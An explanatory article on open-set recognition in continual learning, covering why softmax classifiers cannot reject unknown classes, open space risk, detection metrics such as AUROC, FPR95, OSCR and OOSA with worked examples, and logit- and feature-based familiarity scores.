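# Open-set recognition in continual learning without labelled unknown examples

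## What does it mean to recognise an unseen class while still learning?

Open-set recognition is a classifier's ability to reject inputs from classes it has not learned while sorting other inputs into the classes it has learned. When the classifier keeps learning, the set of unknown classes changes. Suppose developers train an image classifier on photographs of cats and dogs, then in a second round on photographs of birds. The classifier should reject a photograph of a motorbike as unknown after both rounds. It should reject a photograph of a bird after the first round but classify it as "bird" after the second.

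An ordinary classifier has no way to reject either photograph. It ends in a softmax function, which turns the network's raw outputs for the known classes (the logits, z) into probabilities:

p(c | x) = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Softmax normalises over the known classes only, so their probabilities always add up to one. With two classes, the larger probability is at least one half, whatever the image shows. The model therefore labels the motorbike as a cat or a dog after the first round, and as a cat, a dog or a bird after the second. Softmax also discards how weak the evidence was, because it depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 9 for cat and 5 for dog give a cat probability of 0.98, and so do logits of −5 and −9.

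A classifier's top probability can be high even for inputs unlike anything in the training data. In 2015, Bendale and Boult's *Towards Open World Recognition* explained why this happens in classifiers that compare an input with the average of each class. Suppose the average cat is at 0 and the average dog at 1 on a line, and each logit is minus half the squared distance to the class average. An input exactly on the dog average gets a dog probability of 0.62, while an input at 10, far from both averages, gets more than 0.9999. Adding a class also changes the normalisation, so a probability of 0.6 after the first round does not mean the same as 0.6 after the second. Although the highest softmax probability was not designed to measure familiarity, it still carries some information about it, and researchers use it as a baseline score.

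### Open-set recognition and its neighbours

In *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues gave the first formal definition of open-set recognition. They distinguished classification, which chooses among a given set of classes, from recognition, which picks out some classes from a much larger space of things. In what follows, a class is known if the model has trained on it in the current or an earlier round, and unknown if it has not yet done so.

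Recognising an unseen class requires more than declining to answer when unsure. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (Geng, Huang and Chen, 2018) points out that such a reject option still assumes that every input belongs to a known class. The option helps a classifier trained on cats and dogs with a blurred photograph that could be either, but the classifier may be quite confident when it labels a motorbike as one of them.

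Open-set recognition overlaps with novelty detection and out-of-distribution detection. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) defines novelty detection as separating new classes from known ones, without having to identify which known class an input belongs to. Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs from a different distribution than the training data. The difference can be a semantic shift, where a new class appears, or a covariate shift, where a familiar class looks different, as in a pencil sketch of a cat. Open-set recognition concerns semantic shift, so an open-set model should still classify the sketch as a cat.

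Researchers disagree on how much out-of-distribution detection differs from open-set recognition. Yang and colleagues treat the two as generally interchangeable for classification, though out-of-distribution detection covers a broader range of learning tasks. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) instead assigns semantic shift to open-set recognition and covariate shift to out-of-distribution detection. Earlier open-set tests split the classes of one dataset into known and unknown, whereas out-of-distribution tests took their unknowns from other datasets, which usually makes them easier to spot. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, found that this difference had effectively disappeared in work with models trained on images and text together, where open-set recognition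 had become "hard" out-of-distribution detection. The names are now a less reliable way to tell studies apart than whether the unknown inputs come from new classes and whether the model must also classify the known ones.

### Open space risk

Scheirer and colleagues started from the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of examples with a flat boundary. Train one to tell dogs from frogs and birds, and everything on the dog side of the boundary counts as a dog, however far it lies from any dog in the training set. A raccoon that happens to fall on that side becomes a dog. They called the region far from the training examples open space, and argued that nobody has a good basis for assigning a known label there. Their measure of the danger is a ratio:

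R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

Here f(x) is 1 where the classifier accepts an input as the class in question and 0 elsewhere, O is open space, and S is a large ball that contains both O and the training examples of the class. The ratio is the share of the accepted region that lies in open space. Suppose the features lie on a line from −10 to 10, the dog examples fill the stretch from 0 to 2, and the rest is open space. A classifier that accepts everything above 0 accepts a length of 10, of which 8 is open, so its risk is 0.8. Adding a second boundary at 3 reduces the accepted length to 3, of which 1 is open, so the risk falls to one third. The 1-vs-set machine of Scheirer and colleagues similarly adds a second plane parallel to the first and accepts only inputs between the two as dogs.

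A classifier could achieve low open space risk by accepting almost nothing, so the definition minimises R_O(f) + λR_E(f), where R_E measures errors on the training data and λ sets the balance between the two risks. Bendale and Boult proved that if scores fall steadily with distance from the known examples, some threshold always gives zero open space risk, but they warned that a classifier may hardly generalise at that threshold.

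The idea is somewhat less useful in practice with deep networks. In *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels*, Jafarzadeh, Dhamija and colleagues (2020) note that networks which normalise the length of their feature vectors keep all features within a bounded region, so almost any method can claim a bounded risk. They consider overlap between the features of known and unknown classes at least as large a problem. A network trained on cats and dogs may place the motorbike's features among those of the dogs, and then no boundary around the dogs, however tight, will exclude it.

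### From rejecting to learning

Rejecting unknown inputs is only the first step in learning new classes. In the cycle that Bendale and Boult named open-world recognition, the system detects inputs as unknown, a person labels the collected unknowns, and the system learns the new classes and starts again. They wrote K_t for the set of known classes at time t and reserved the label 0 for "unknown". If labelling turns up m new classes, K_{t+1} consists of K_t and those m classes. The learning step has to add them without retraining the whole system.

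The Nearest Non-Outlier algorithm stores one average per class. The score for a class falls with distance from its average and reaches zero at a fixed radius, and an input outside every radius counts as unknown. Learning a new class means computing one more average. In a test on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, with 500 known and 500 unknown classes, the algorithm improved on a plain nearest-average classifier by almost 74%. Much of that gap arose because the plain classifier could not reject an input, so every unknown image counted as an error.

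This way of adding classes takes little computation because the features stay fixed after an initial phase. A further difficulty arises when a neural network keeps adjusting its features. This difficulty is the subject of continual learning, which means learning step by step from data whose distribution changes over time. In the common version, the data arrive as a sequence of tasks, each a batch of labelled classes. For example, the first task might contain cats and dogs, and the second birds. Training on birds moves the network's parameters towards values that suit birds, and so probably away from those that suited cats and dogs. The resulting loss of performance on earlier tasks is called forgetting. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) explains that lack of capacity is not the cause, because the same network can learn both tasks when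 their examples are interleaved.

Many companies avoid the issue by retraining from scratch on all their data, which takes a great deal of computation. A replay buffer, a small store of examples from earlier tasks, requires less. During training on birds, the network reduces the sum of its errors on the birds and on the stored cats and dogs. Privacy rules or limited memory can rule out even a buffer. Udayangani, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning*, work without one, so after each task they have only that task's training data. After training on birds, their model must still accept cats as a known class, with no cat photographs left to check its scores against.

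Settings also differ in what the model receives at test time. In task-incremental learning, each test input comes with its task identity, a label saying which task it belongs to. In class-incremental learning, the model doesn't receive this label and must choose among all classes seen so far. Van de Ven and colleagues give the example of a first task with pianos and guitars and a second with saxophones and violins. A task-incremental model only has to tell a piano from a guitar or a saxophone from a violin, while a class-incremental model must distinguish all four. They also warn against a common confusion about the term "task-based" learning, which means only that the training data arrive task by task, whether or not the task identity is available later.

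For a long time, research on continual learning and research on open-set recognition had little contact. Mundt, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks*, criticised continual learning studies for concentrating on forgetting and testing models only on classes from training. Barcina-Blanco, Lobo and colleagues (2023), in *Managing the unknown*, still found few works that explicitly addressed open-set recognition in continual learning. Udayangani and colleagues (2026) describe much the same situation and report that most existing attempts either attach a standard score to a continual learner or rely on stored data.

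### The decision rule and its moving target

Nearly all the methods share one rule. The model computes a familiarity score S(x), a number that is higher when the input looks more like the known classes, and compares it with a threshold η:

- if S(x) ≥ η, accept the input and answer with the highest-scoring class in K_t;
- if S(x) < η, answer "unknown".

The score and the choice of class may come from different parts of the model. A higher threshold rejects more motorbikes but also more cats, so changing it reduces one kind of error and increases the other. In continual learning, both K_t and the network that computes S change with every task, so a threshold chosen after the first task may not suit the second.

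The correct answers change as well. If motorbikes become the third task, they run as follows:

| Photograph | After cats and dogs | After birds | After motorbikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | cat | cat | cat |
| Bird | unknown | bird | bird |
| Motorbike | unknown | unknown | motorbike |

A class is therefore unknown only relative to a particular point in training. Scheirer and colleagues proposed a measure of how open a problem is, which Geng and colleagues later revised to 1 − √(2·C_train / (C_train + C_test)), where C_train and C_test are the numbers of training and test classes. For a test with cats, dogs, birds and motorbikes, it falls from 0.18 after the first task to 0.07 after the second and zero after the third. In real use it never reaches zero, because there are always more classes that nobody has taught the model.

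Researchers must decide which unknown classes to present at each step. Udayangani and colleagues take them from the next task, so that birds, for example, serve as the unknowns just before the model learns them, and a sequence of N tasks yields N − 1 tests. Because both the known and the unknown classes change between tests, a drop in performance may simply reflect a harder batch of unknowns. Bendale and Boult kept a separate pool of classes that the system never learned, which lets them measure how well it rejects the same unknowns as the known set grows.

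### What a method may use about the unknown

Methods also differ in what information about unknown classes they use in training or in setting the threshold, and comparisons that ignore this can mislead. The strictest methods use none, so the boundary between known and unknown must be estimated from labelled examples of the known classes alone.

Other methods create stand-ins for unknown classes, called pseudo-unknowns. Some generate synthetic images meant to fall just outside the known classes. Others hold back a few known classes and treat them as unknown, as Bendale and Boult did to choose the radius in their algorithm. Neither approach uses real unknowns, and the weakness of both is that the stand-ins may not resemble the unknowns the model will encounter.

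A third group has real but unlabelled examples, such as a stream of user photographs in which motorbikes appear among the cats. *Open-world Machine Learning* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes how novel class discovery, which automatically groups such inputs into new classes, may train on this kind of data.

In the most favourable setting, training includes real examples labelled as belonging to none of the known classes. Geng and colleagues call these known unknowns, as opposed to unknown unknowns, about which training gives no information. Outlier exposure, reviewed by Zhu and colleagues, uses such examples to train the network to spread its probabilities evenly over the known classes. Barcina-Blanco and colleagues object that this conflicts with the assumptions of open-set recognition, and methods that do without labelled unknowns cannot use it. In continual learning, some unknown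 classes do eventually receive labels. If a model has learned only cats and dogs, labelled bird photographs are labelled unknowns when they arrive, but training on them immediately makes birds a known class.

Large pretrained networks make these distinctions less clear. A developer may use no motorbike labels but still build on a network already trained on thousands of motorbike images. *Beyond Proposals* (2026), a study of detecting unknown objects within images, acknowledges that its own frozen pretrained encoder may hold general information about the supposedly unknown categories, and that a strict test would require auditing the pretraining data. Miyai and colleagues report that researchers have adapted the definition instead. For CLIP, a widely used model trained on images and text, an input counts as unknown when it belongs to none of the classes the user names, regardless of what was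 in the pretraining data.

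## How is detection of unknowns measured?

A classifier that can answer "unknown" makes two kinds of detection error. If it has learned cats but not motorbikes, it may reject a cat as unknown or accept a motorbike as a known class. Detection measures differ mainly in how they combine these errors and whether they require a threshold.

### Two rates and a threshold

In what follows the known classes count as the positive class, as they do in *Class Anchor Clustering* (2020). The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of known inputs that the model accepts as known, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unknown inputs that it wrongly accepts. For a familiarity score S and a threshold η:

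TPR(η) = (known inputs with S(x) ≥ η) / (all known inputs)

FPR(η) = (unknown inputs with S(x) ≥ η) / (all unknown inputs)

Both rates measure only whether the model separates known inputs from unknown ones, so a cat that it accepts as known but labels as a dog still counts as a true positive.

Suppose a test contains five known inputs with scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and five unknown inputs with scores 0.75, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The two rates then depend on the threshold as follows:

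| Threshold | Known inputs accepted (TPR) | Unknown inputs accepted (FPR) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 40% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% |

At a threshold of 0.6, the model accepts 80% of the known inputs and 20% of the unknown ones. At 0.5 it accepts one more unknown input but no more known ones, so 0.6 is better. The choice between 0.6 and 0.4 depends on whether it is worse to reject known inputs or to accept unknown ones.

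### The ROC curve and the area under it

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR at every threshold. The area under it, the AUROC, summarises the curve in one number. In the example, the curve has a height of 0.4 over the first fifth of the horizontal axis, 0.8 over the second and 1 over the remaining three, so the area is 0.2 × (0.4 + 0.8 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 0.84.

The AUROC is also the probability that a random known input scores higher than a random unknown one, with ties counted as half. The example has five known and five unknown inputs, which make 25 pairs. The known inputs at 0.9 and 0.8 outscore all five unknowns, those at 0.7 and 0.6 outscore four each, and the one at 0.4 outscores three. The known input therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.84. A score with no information about familiarity would give an AUROC of about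 0.5.

Researchers often also report FPR95, which is the FPR at the point on the curve where the model accepts 95% of the known inputs. With only five known inputs, the model has to accept all of them to reach 95%, which requires a threshold of 0.4 and gives an FPR of 40%. The single known input at 0.4 accounts for half of that FPR. Because FPR95 depends heavily on the lowest-scoring known inputs, it tends to be less stable than AUROC. When Udayangani and colleagues repeated a 20-task experiment with different class orders, one classifier's FPR95 averaged 44.0% with a standard deviation of 7.8 points, while its AUROC averaged 85.4% with a standard deviation of 1.2 points.

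AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a high value does not show that a deployed threshold works. Halving every score in the example preserves the order and leaves the AUROC at 0.84, but a threshold of 0.6 chosen before the change now rejects every input, known or unknown. This matters particularly in continual learning, where each new task changes the network that computes the scores.

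FPR95 has a similar limitation, because the evaluator uses the scores of the known test inputs to find the threshold that accepts 95% of them. Udayangani and colleagues describe both AUROC and FPR as threshold-independent, which is true in the sense that nobody has to choose a threshold in advance. A developer, however, has to set the threshold using earlier data, and in use it may accept 80% of known inputs, or 99%.

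### The AUROC of yes-or-no decisions

Some detectors output only a decision, which amounts to a score of 1 for "known" and 0 for "unknown". Their AUROC follows from the two rates. A random known input outscores a random unknown one when the model accepts the first and rejects the second, which has probability TPR × (1 − FPR). The two tie when the model accepts both or rejects both, which has probability TPR × FPR + (1 − TPR) × (1 − FPR). Counting ties as half:

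AUROC = TPR(1 − FPR) + ½[TPR·FPR + (1 − TPR)(1 − FPR)] = (1 + TPR − FPR) / 2

At the threshold of 0.6, this gives (1 + 0.8 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.8. The graded scores gave 0.84. The values differ because the decisions discard the order of the inputs within the accepted and rejected groups.

The formula can also be used to check published results. Since TPR cannot exceed 1, the AUROC of yes-or-no decisions cannot exceed 1 − FPR/2. *Learning to Prompt Knowledge Transfer for Open-World Continual Learning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports an average AUROC of 92.69% and an average FPR of 39.71% for the same method on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Yes-or-no decisions with that FPR could have an AUROC of at most 80.1%. The reported AUROC must therefore have been computed from something finer-grained than the decisions behind the FPR, so it does not show whether the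 threshold that produced those decisions was a good one.

### Average precision and the mix of inputs

Precision is the share of accepted inputs that are known. To compute average precision, an evaluator ranks all inputs from the highest score down, calculates the precision at each known input, and takes the mean. In the example the values are 1, 1, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/7, and their mean is 0.85. The evaluator can also treat the unknown class as positive and start from the lowest score, which gives values of 1, 1, 1, 4/5 and 5/8 and a mean of 0.89.

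Unlike AUROC and FPR, average precision depends on the ratio of known to unknown inputs in the test. Suppose the example contained ten copies of each unknown input. The AUROC would still be 0.84, and the FPR at each threshold would not change. With the known class as positive, average precision would fall from 0.85 to 0.54, because each unknown input scored above a known one would count as ten false positives instead of one. With the unknown class as positive, it would rise from 0.89 to 0.98. An uninformative score has an average precision roughly equal to the share of positives in the test.

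Precision is useful in practice because it measures how far a user can trust an input that the model has accepted. A precision score from a test carries over to real use only if the test has about the same mix of known and unknown inputs, and developers rarely know in advance how common unknown inputs will be.

### Requiring the right class

None of these measures checks whether the model gives the right label to the known inputs it accepts. The correct classification rate (CCR) does:

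CCR(η) = (known inputs with S(x) ≥ η and the right class) / (all known inputs)

Plotting CCR against FPR gives the open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve. According to *OpenAUC* (2022), it adapts a curve from face recognition, where a system has to identify the people on its list and turn strangers away. Many authors also use the name OSCR for the area under this curve:

OSCR = ∫₀¹ CCR(FPR) dFPR

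This area is also the share of known–unknown pairs in which the known input scores higher and is classified correctly. Suppose the model mislabels the known input that scored 0.8 in the example. The five pairs in which this input scored higher no longer count, so the OSCR is 16/25 = 0.64. If the model had instead mislabelled the input that scored 0.4, only three pairs would drop out, and the OSCR would be 0.72. Confident mistakes therefore lower the OSCR more. In both cases the OSCR cannot exceed 0.8, the model's accuracy on known inputs when it rejects nothing (its closed-set accuracy).

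*Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) "vigorously" discourages AUROC for open-set recognition because it evaluates only the separation of known from unknown. AUROC and OSCR can rank methods differently. *Towards Effective Open-set Graph Class-incremental Learning* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested methods that classify the nodes of a graph while the set of classes grows. On a co-authorship graph, where each node is an author, G²Pxy had a higher AUROC than ERGNN (0.759 against 0.744) but a lower OSCR (0.627 against 0.647) and a much lower closed-set accuracy (0.693 against 0.801).

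AUROC is still useful in continual learning because, together with closed-set accuracy, it can show whether detection or classification got worse. OSCR alone cannot show this, because it falls when a model forgets how to tell cats from dogs, even if the model separates both from motorbikes as well as before.

The area under either curve covers thresholds that nobody would use, such as those that accept almost every unknown. *LORD* (2023) reports CCR only where the FPR is between 0 and 10%, because most applications need to classify well while letting few unknowns through. *SmoothOperator* (2026) gives the CCR at an FPR of 5% as well as the OSCR.

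*Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice of measure can change which detection score looks better. It compared two scores on networks trained on four classes of small photographs and tested with ten unknown classes. One was the highest softmax probability, and the other, GHOST, divides the highest logit by a measure of how far the input's features lie from the average for its class. GHOST had the higher AUROC (95.1% against 93.7%) and the higher OSCR (93.0% against 92.2%), but at an FPR of 1% its CCR was 28.1%, against 63.8% for the softmax score. A developer who can tolerate very few false acceptances would therefore have chosen the worse score by relying on either AUROC or OSCR.

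### Measures at a fixed threshold

A deployed model uses one threshold, so its users experience only the errors at that threshold. The CCR on known inputs and the unknown rejection rate (1 − FPR) describe these errors, and several measures combine the two rates.

The simplest way to combine the CCR and the rejection rate is to take their mean. In the example, with the input at 0.8 mislabelled and a threshold of 0.6, the CCR is 0.6 and the rejection rate is 0.8, so the mean is 0.70. If TPR replaces CCR, the mean becomes (TPR + 1 − FPR)/2, which is the AUROC of yes-or-no decisions. A model that rejects everything still gets a mean of 0.5. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the product, gives such a model zero. In the example it is 0.69, so the two means differ little unless one of the rates is very low.

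Operational open-set accuracy (OOSA) instead weights the two rates by the composition of the test:

OOSA = α·CCR(η*) + (1 − α)·(1 − FPR(η*))

Here α is the share of known inputs in the test, and η* is the threshold that gives the highest value on separate validation data. OOSA is the share of all test inputs that receive the correct answer. Van den Bergh and colleagues describe this as weighting known and unknown samples equally, which is true of individual inputs, but the two groups get equal weight only if they are the same size. With nine known inputs for every unknown one, the example's rates would give an OOSA of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.62.

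Threshold-free and operational measures can disagree sharply. In a harder test by van den Bergh and colleagues, on ImageNet classes that resemble one another, they compared an ordinary network with one that had an extra output for "none of these classes". They trained that output on labelled examples of other classes, which the methods in this field do without, but the lesson about measurement does not depend on it. Both networks used the highest softmax probability among the known classes as the score:

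| Measure | Ordinary network | Network with extra output |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-set accuracy | 74.0% | 76.9% |
| AUROC | 80.1% | 84.5% |
| OSCR | 64.9% | 68.5% |
| OOSA | 76.4% | 65.2% |

The second network, which has the extra output, scored higher than the ordinary one on every metric that needs no threshold, but 11 points lower once the threshold was fixed. The threshold was chosen on validation data and evidently suited the second network badly. Perhaps the validation data contained the classes that this network had learned to reject, in which case a low threshold would have looked safe. Using the highest logit instead of the softmax probability reversed the result, with the second network scoring 79.7% and the ordinary one 78.8%.

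Van den Bergh and colleagues rely mainly on OSCR and OOSA, and use AUROC and closed-set accuracy to interpret them. *SmoothOperator* rejects OOSA because setting its threshold requires a surrogate set of unknowns, often from another dataset. This objection is serious when developers have no labelled unknowns, because the result then depends partly on how well the surrogates resemble the unknowns in the test. But leaving out all operational measures would hide failures like the one in the table. A reasonable compromise is to set the threshold on held-out known inputs, for instance to accept 95% of them, and report the resulting TPR and FPR on the test.

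Evaluators can also undermine a fixed-threshold measure by choosing the threshold on the test data. *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (2022) criticises this practice for the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of positives found. Authors often report only the highest F1 over all thresholds, which developers could not count on achieving.

### Averaging over a sequence

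A continual learner produces new results after every task, which evaluators have to summarise. *OpenCIL* (Miao, Pang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for detection in class-incremental learning, averages each measure over all steps of the sequence. Udayangani and colleagues also report this average, but their main figures come from the last test alone, where they compare each past task separately with the unknowns and average over the tasks.

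Averaging FPR95 over the steps can make a model look better than it is at the end of training, because the average includes early tests, when the model has had little to forget. For a standard linear classifier on five tasks of bird photographs, Udayangani and colleagues found an FPR95 of 54.1% averaged over the steps and 66.2% at the last one. The last-step figure is the relevant one for someone who intends to use the model once training ends.

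Averaging FPR95 over past tasks can understate a model's FPR, because each task gets its own threshold. Suppose that in the example the known inputs at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 come from the newest task and those at 0.6 and 0.4 from an older one. Accepting all the new inputs takes a threshold of 0.7, with an FPR of 20%, and accepting all the old ones takes 0.4, with an FPR of 40%. The average is 30%. But a class-incremental model is not told which task an input comes from and may have only one threshold. It then has to use 0.4 to accept all five inputs, so it cannot achieve an FPR below 40%.

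AUROC works better here because the per-task values, weighted by each task's number of known inputs, average to the overall value. AUROC is 14/15 for the new task and 7/10 for the old one, and their weighted average is the overall 0.84. If the tasks have equally many known test inputs, the plain average also equals the overall value.

Pooling all the known inputs avoids the problem of separate thresholds but can hide how unevenly the errors are spread across tasks. At a threshold of 0.6, the model accepts all of the new known inputs and half of the old ones, or 80% overall. With ten equally large tasks, a model can accept 95% of known inputs while rejecting half of those from its oldest task. Udayangani and colleagues therefore also plot the FPR separately for each past task and find that it is considerably higher for the older ones.

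The ratio of known to unknown inputs also tends to change over a sequence of tasks. If the unknowns at each step come from the next of ten equal tasks, there is one known input per unknown at the first test and nine at the last. If a model never rejects an input and classifies 70% of known inputs correctly at every test, its OOSA would rise from 0.35 to 0.63 without any improvement in the model. Average precision with the known class as positive would rise in the same way.

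Miao and colleagues prevent this drift by testing on a fraction t/T of each set of unknowns after t of T tasks. Over ten tasks, for example, the number of house-number images in the test grows from about 2,600 to 26,000, while the number of known test images grows from 1,000 to 10,000. This keeps average precision comparable between steps, but not between sets of unknowns. At the last step, texture images make up 36% of the inputs in one test, and photographs of places make up 77% in another. With unknowns as the positive class, an uninformative score would therefore get an average precision of roughly 36% on the first test and 77% on the second.

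### Where the test unknowns come from

Evaluators usually take unknowns from future tasks or from outside datasets. Li and colleagues use the classes of the next task, as do Udayangani and colleagues. Chen and colleagues hold out some classes as unknowns at each task and teach them in the next one. In one of their sequences, the first task has eight known and five unknown classes. The second task teaches those five along with three others, and introduces five new unknowns.

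Using classes from future tasks as unknowns tests the whole cycle realistically, because the model has to reject a class first and learn it later. If all tasks come from one dataset, the unknown images resemble the known ones in style, so the model has to recognise that the class is new. Because the unknowns change at every step, researchers usually shuffle the class order and average the results. This evens out differences in difficulty between tasks but does not provide a fixed set of unknowns throughout the sequence.

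Unknowns from future tasks are not always similar to the known classes. Li and colleagues use two task sequences, and in one of them each task is a whole dataset, such as bird photographs, pictures of clothing or images of letters. A detector may succeed on this sequence by responding to a change in image style.

Outside datasets can remain unknown at every step, which makes steps easier to compare. For models that learn CIFAR-100, Miao and colleagues use two near datasets of other everyday objects, which differ little in meaning from the known classes. They also use four far datasets of handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and places, which usually look different as well. Outside images may show a known class, so evaluators have to filter them. Their benchmark excludes 2,502 such images from one near dataset and 2,727 from the photographs of places.

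The labels "near" and "far" are only a rough guide to difficulty. For one combination of learner and score in the benchmark, the AUROC was 71% and 73% on the two near datasets, but on the far datasets it ranged from 56% for textures to 87% for handwritten digits. The average over all six datasets was 70%, which gives little idea of how well the model detects any particular kind of unknown.

Tests can also control how similar the known and unknown classes are within one dataset. Van den Bergh and colleagues use ImageNet tests in which these classes are chosen by their distance in a hierarchy of word meanings. With the same training method and the same softmax score, AUROC was 95.3% in the test with the least similar classes and 80.1% in a harder one. The different known classes may explain part of this gap, but the gap is far larger than most differences between methods. Bendale and Boult's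 separate pool of unknowns may be the most informative design for a sequence. It also keeps the image style fixed, but it leaves fewer classes to teach.

### Comparing figures from different papers

Papers can use the name FPR95 (false positive rate at 95% true positive rate) for different quantities, depending on which class they treat as positive. If the unknown class is positive, FPR95 is the share of known inputs that the model rejects when it rejects 95% of the unknowns. In the example, rejecting all five unknowns requires a threshold above 0.75, which also rejects three of the five known inputs. The same scores therefore give an FPR95 of 60% under this convention and 40% when the known class is positive, while AUROC is 0.84 under both.

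The papers discussed here agree in treating FPR as the share of unknowns accepted, but they differ in most other respects:

| Study | Where it takes the FPR | Positive class for average precision | Test unknowns | Summary over a sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | 95% of known inputs accepted | unknown | six outside datasets for each set of known classes | average over steps |
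| Udayangani and colleagues | 95% of known inputs accepted | each in turn | next task | average over past tasks at the last test; also over steps |
| Li and colleagues | no TPR stated | not used | next task | average over past tasks |
| Chen and colleagues | all thresholds, through OSCR | not used | classes set aside at each task | average over tasks |
| Van den Bergh and colleagues | CCR at FPRs from 0.01% to 100% | not used | similar or dissimilar classes, mostly from one dataset | no sequence |
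| *SmoothOperator* | CCR at an FPR of 5% | not used | unseen classes | no sequence |
| *LORD* | CCR at FPRs from 0 to 10% | not used | classes used as unknowns in training, and new ones | no sequence |

A developer can estimate the threshold that accepts 95% of known inputs (a TPR of 95%) from held-out known inputs alone, but finding the threshold that accepts 5% of unknowns (an FPR of 5%) requires labelled unknowns. The CCR at an FPR of 5% can therefore be used to compare methods on a test set that contains labelled unknowns, but a developer who has none cannot use it to set a threshold for deployment.

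An FPR without a stated TPR is the hardest figure to interpret. In the example, a threshold of 0.8 reduces the FPR to zero, but the model then rejects 60% of the inputs it should recognise.

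## Which scores tell known inputs from unknown ones?

A developer can compute a familiarity score from the classifier's outputs, from the position of an input's features, or from a statistical model of how far known examples are from their class average. In continual learning, some of these scores need only the current network, while others need information about earlier classes, whose training images may no longer be available.

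In the formulas, z(x) denotes the logits and φ(x) the features, which are the numbers the network computes just before its final layer. Higher scores mean more familiar inputs, so distances get a minus sign.

### Scores from the classifier's outputs

The baseline score is the highest softmax probability, p_max(x) = max_c p(c | x). Entropy takes all the probabilities into account:

H(x) = −Σ_c p(c | x) log p(c | x)

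Entropy is highest when the probabilities are equal, so the familiarity score is −H(x). With two known classes, −H and p_max always rank inputs in the same order. With more classes the orders can differ, but both scores still depend only on the differences between logits.

Two other scores keep the overall level of the logits. One is simply the maximum logit, max_c z_c(x). Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the other, the energy score:

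S_energy(x) = log Σ_c exp(z_c(x)) = max_c z_c(x) − log p_max(x)

The second form shows that the energy score exceeds the maximum logit by at most log K, where K is the number of known classes. Four sets of logits for cat, dog and bird show how the scores disagree:

| Input | Logits | p_max | Entropy | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 5, 4 | 0.976 | 0.13 | 9 | 9.02 |
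| B | 3, −1, −2 | 0.976 | 0.13 | 3 | 3.02 |
| C | 5, 5, 5 | 0.333 | 1.10 | 5 | 6.10 |
| D | 5.5, 0, 0 | 0.992 | 0.05 | 5.5 | 5.51 |

A and B have the same softmax probabilities, so no threshold on p_max or entropy can accept one and reject the other. A threshold of 4 on the maximum logit or the energy score accepts A and rejects B. The maximum logit is higher for D than for C, but the energy score is higher for C because it adds up the evidence for all three classes.

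Real images can behave like A and B. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a network gave a known image a top probability of 1.0 and a photograph of a house number 0.99, but their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, replacing p_max with the energy score reduced the average FPR95 over six sets of unknown images from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and AUROC fell on textures and house numbers.

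The evidence for using the maximum logit comes from tests with many classes. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) points out that softmax can divide the probability among classes that look alike. A clear photograph of a husky may get a low p_max because the network was also trained on malamutes, even though the husky logit is high. The maximum logit did better than p_max on both ImageNet and a large collection of scenes. This advantage was harder to see in earlier tests with few classes.

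The theory behind the energy score is less well supported than these results. Liu and colleagues argue that the score follows the probability density of the inputs, so a low score marks an unlikely image. However, the usual training loss, −log p(y | x) for the correct class y, depends only on differences between logits. Adding 100 to every logit of an image would change its energy score by 100 without changing its loss. Liu and colleagues reply, in effect, that training still tends to raise the score of known images because each step raises the correct logit. That is plausible, but it does not determine how the network scores unknown images, which are absent from training.

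Van den Bergh and colleagues offer a more concrete explanation. Leaving out any constant term, each logit is the product of the feature vector's length, the length of the class's weight vector, and the cosine of the angle between them. Training drives the correct class's probability towards one, which requires its logit to be well above the others. With three classes, a gap of 5.3 over each of the others guarantees a probability above 0.99. Training usually also keeps the weights small, so the feature vectors of known images have to be long. Unknown images often have shorter feature vectors, and so lower logits.

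Unknown images do not always have shorter feature vectors than known ones. PostMax, one of the scores that van den Bergh and colleagues tested, is based on the finding that unknown images have longer feature vectors in large-scale data. It therefore divides the maximum logit by the vector's length (plus one, in their version).

ODIN, short for "out-of-distribution detector for neural networks", keeps the softmax but changes what goes into it:

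S_ODIN(x) = max_c exp(z_c(x′)/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j(x′)/T)

The temperature T is a large number, and x′ is the input after a small change to its pixels that raises the top probability. This change is meant to raise that probability more for known images than for unknown ones. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) attributes ODIN's effectiveness to the temperature, which moves the score partway back towards the logits. At a high temperature, the score ranks inputs by how far the maximum logit lies above the average logit. That gap is 3 for both A and B, so temperature alone cannot separate them. ODIN also requires choosing T and the size of the pixel change, while the energy score in its usual form has no settings to tune.

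### Distances between features

If known classes form compact groups in feature space, an input far from all of them is probably unknown. The simplest such score is the distance to the nearest class average μ_c:

S_mean(x) = −min_c ‖φ(x) − μ_c‖

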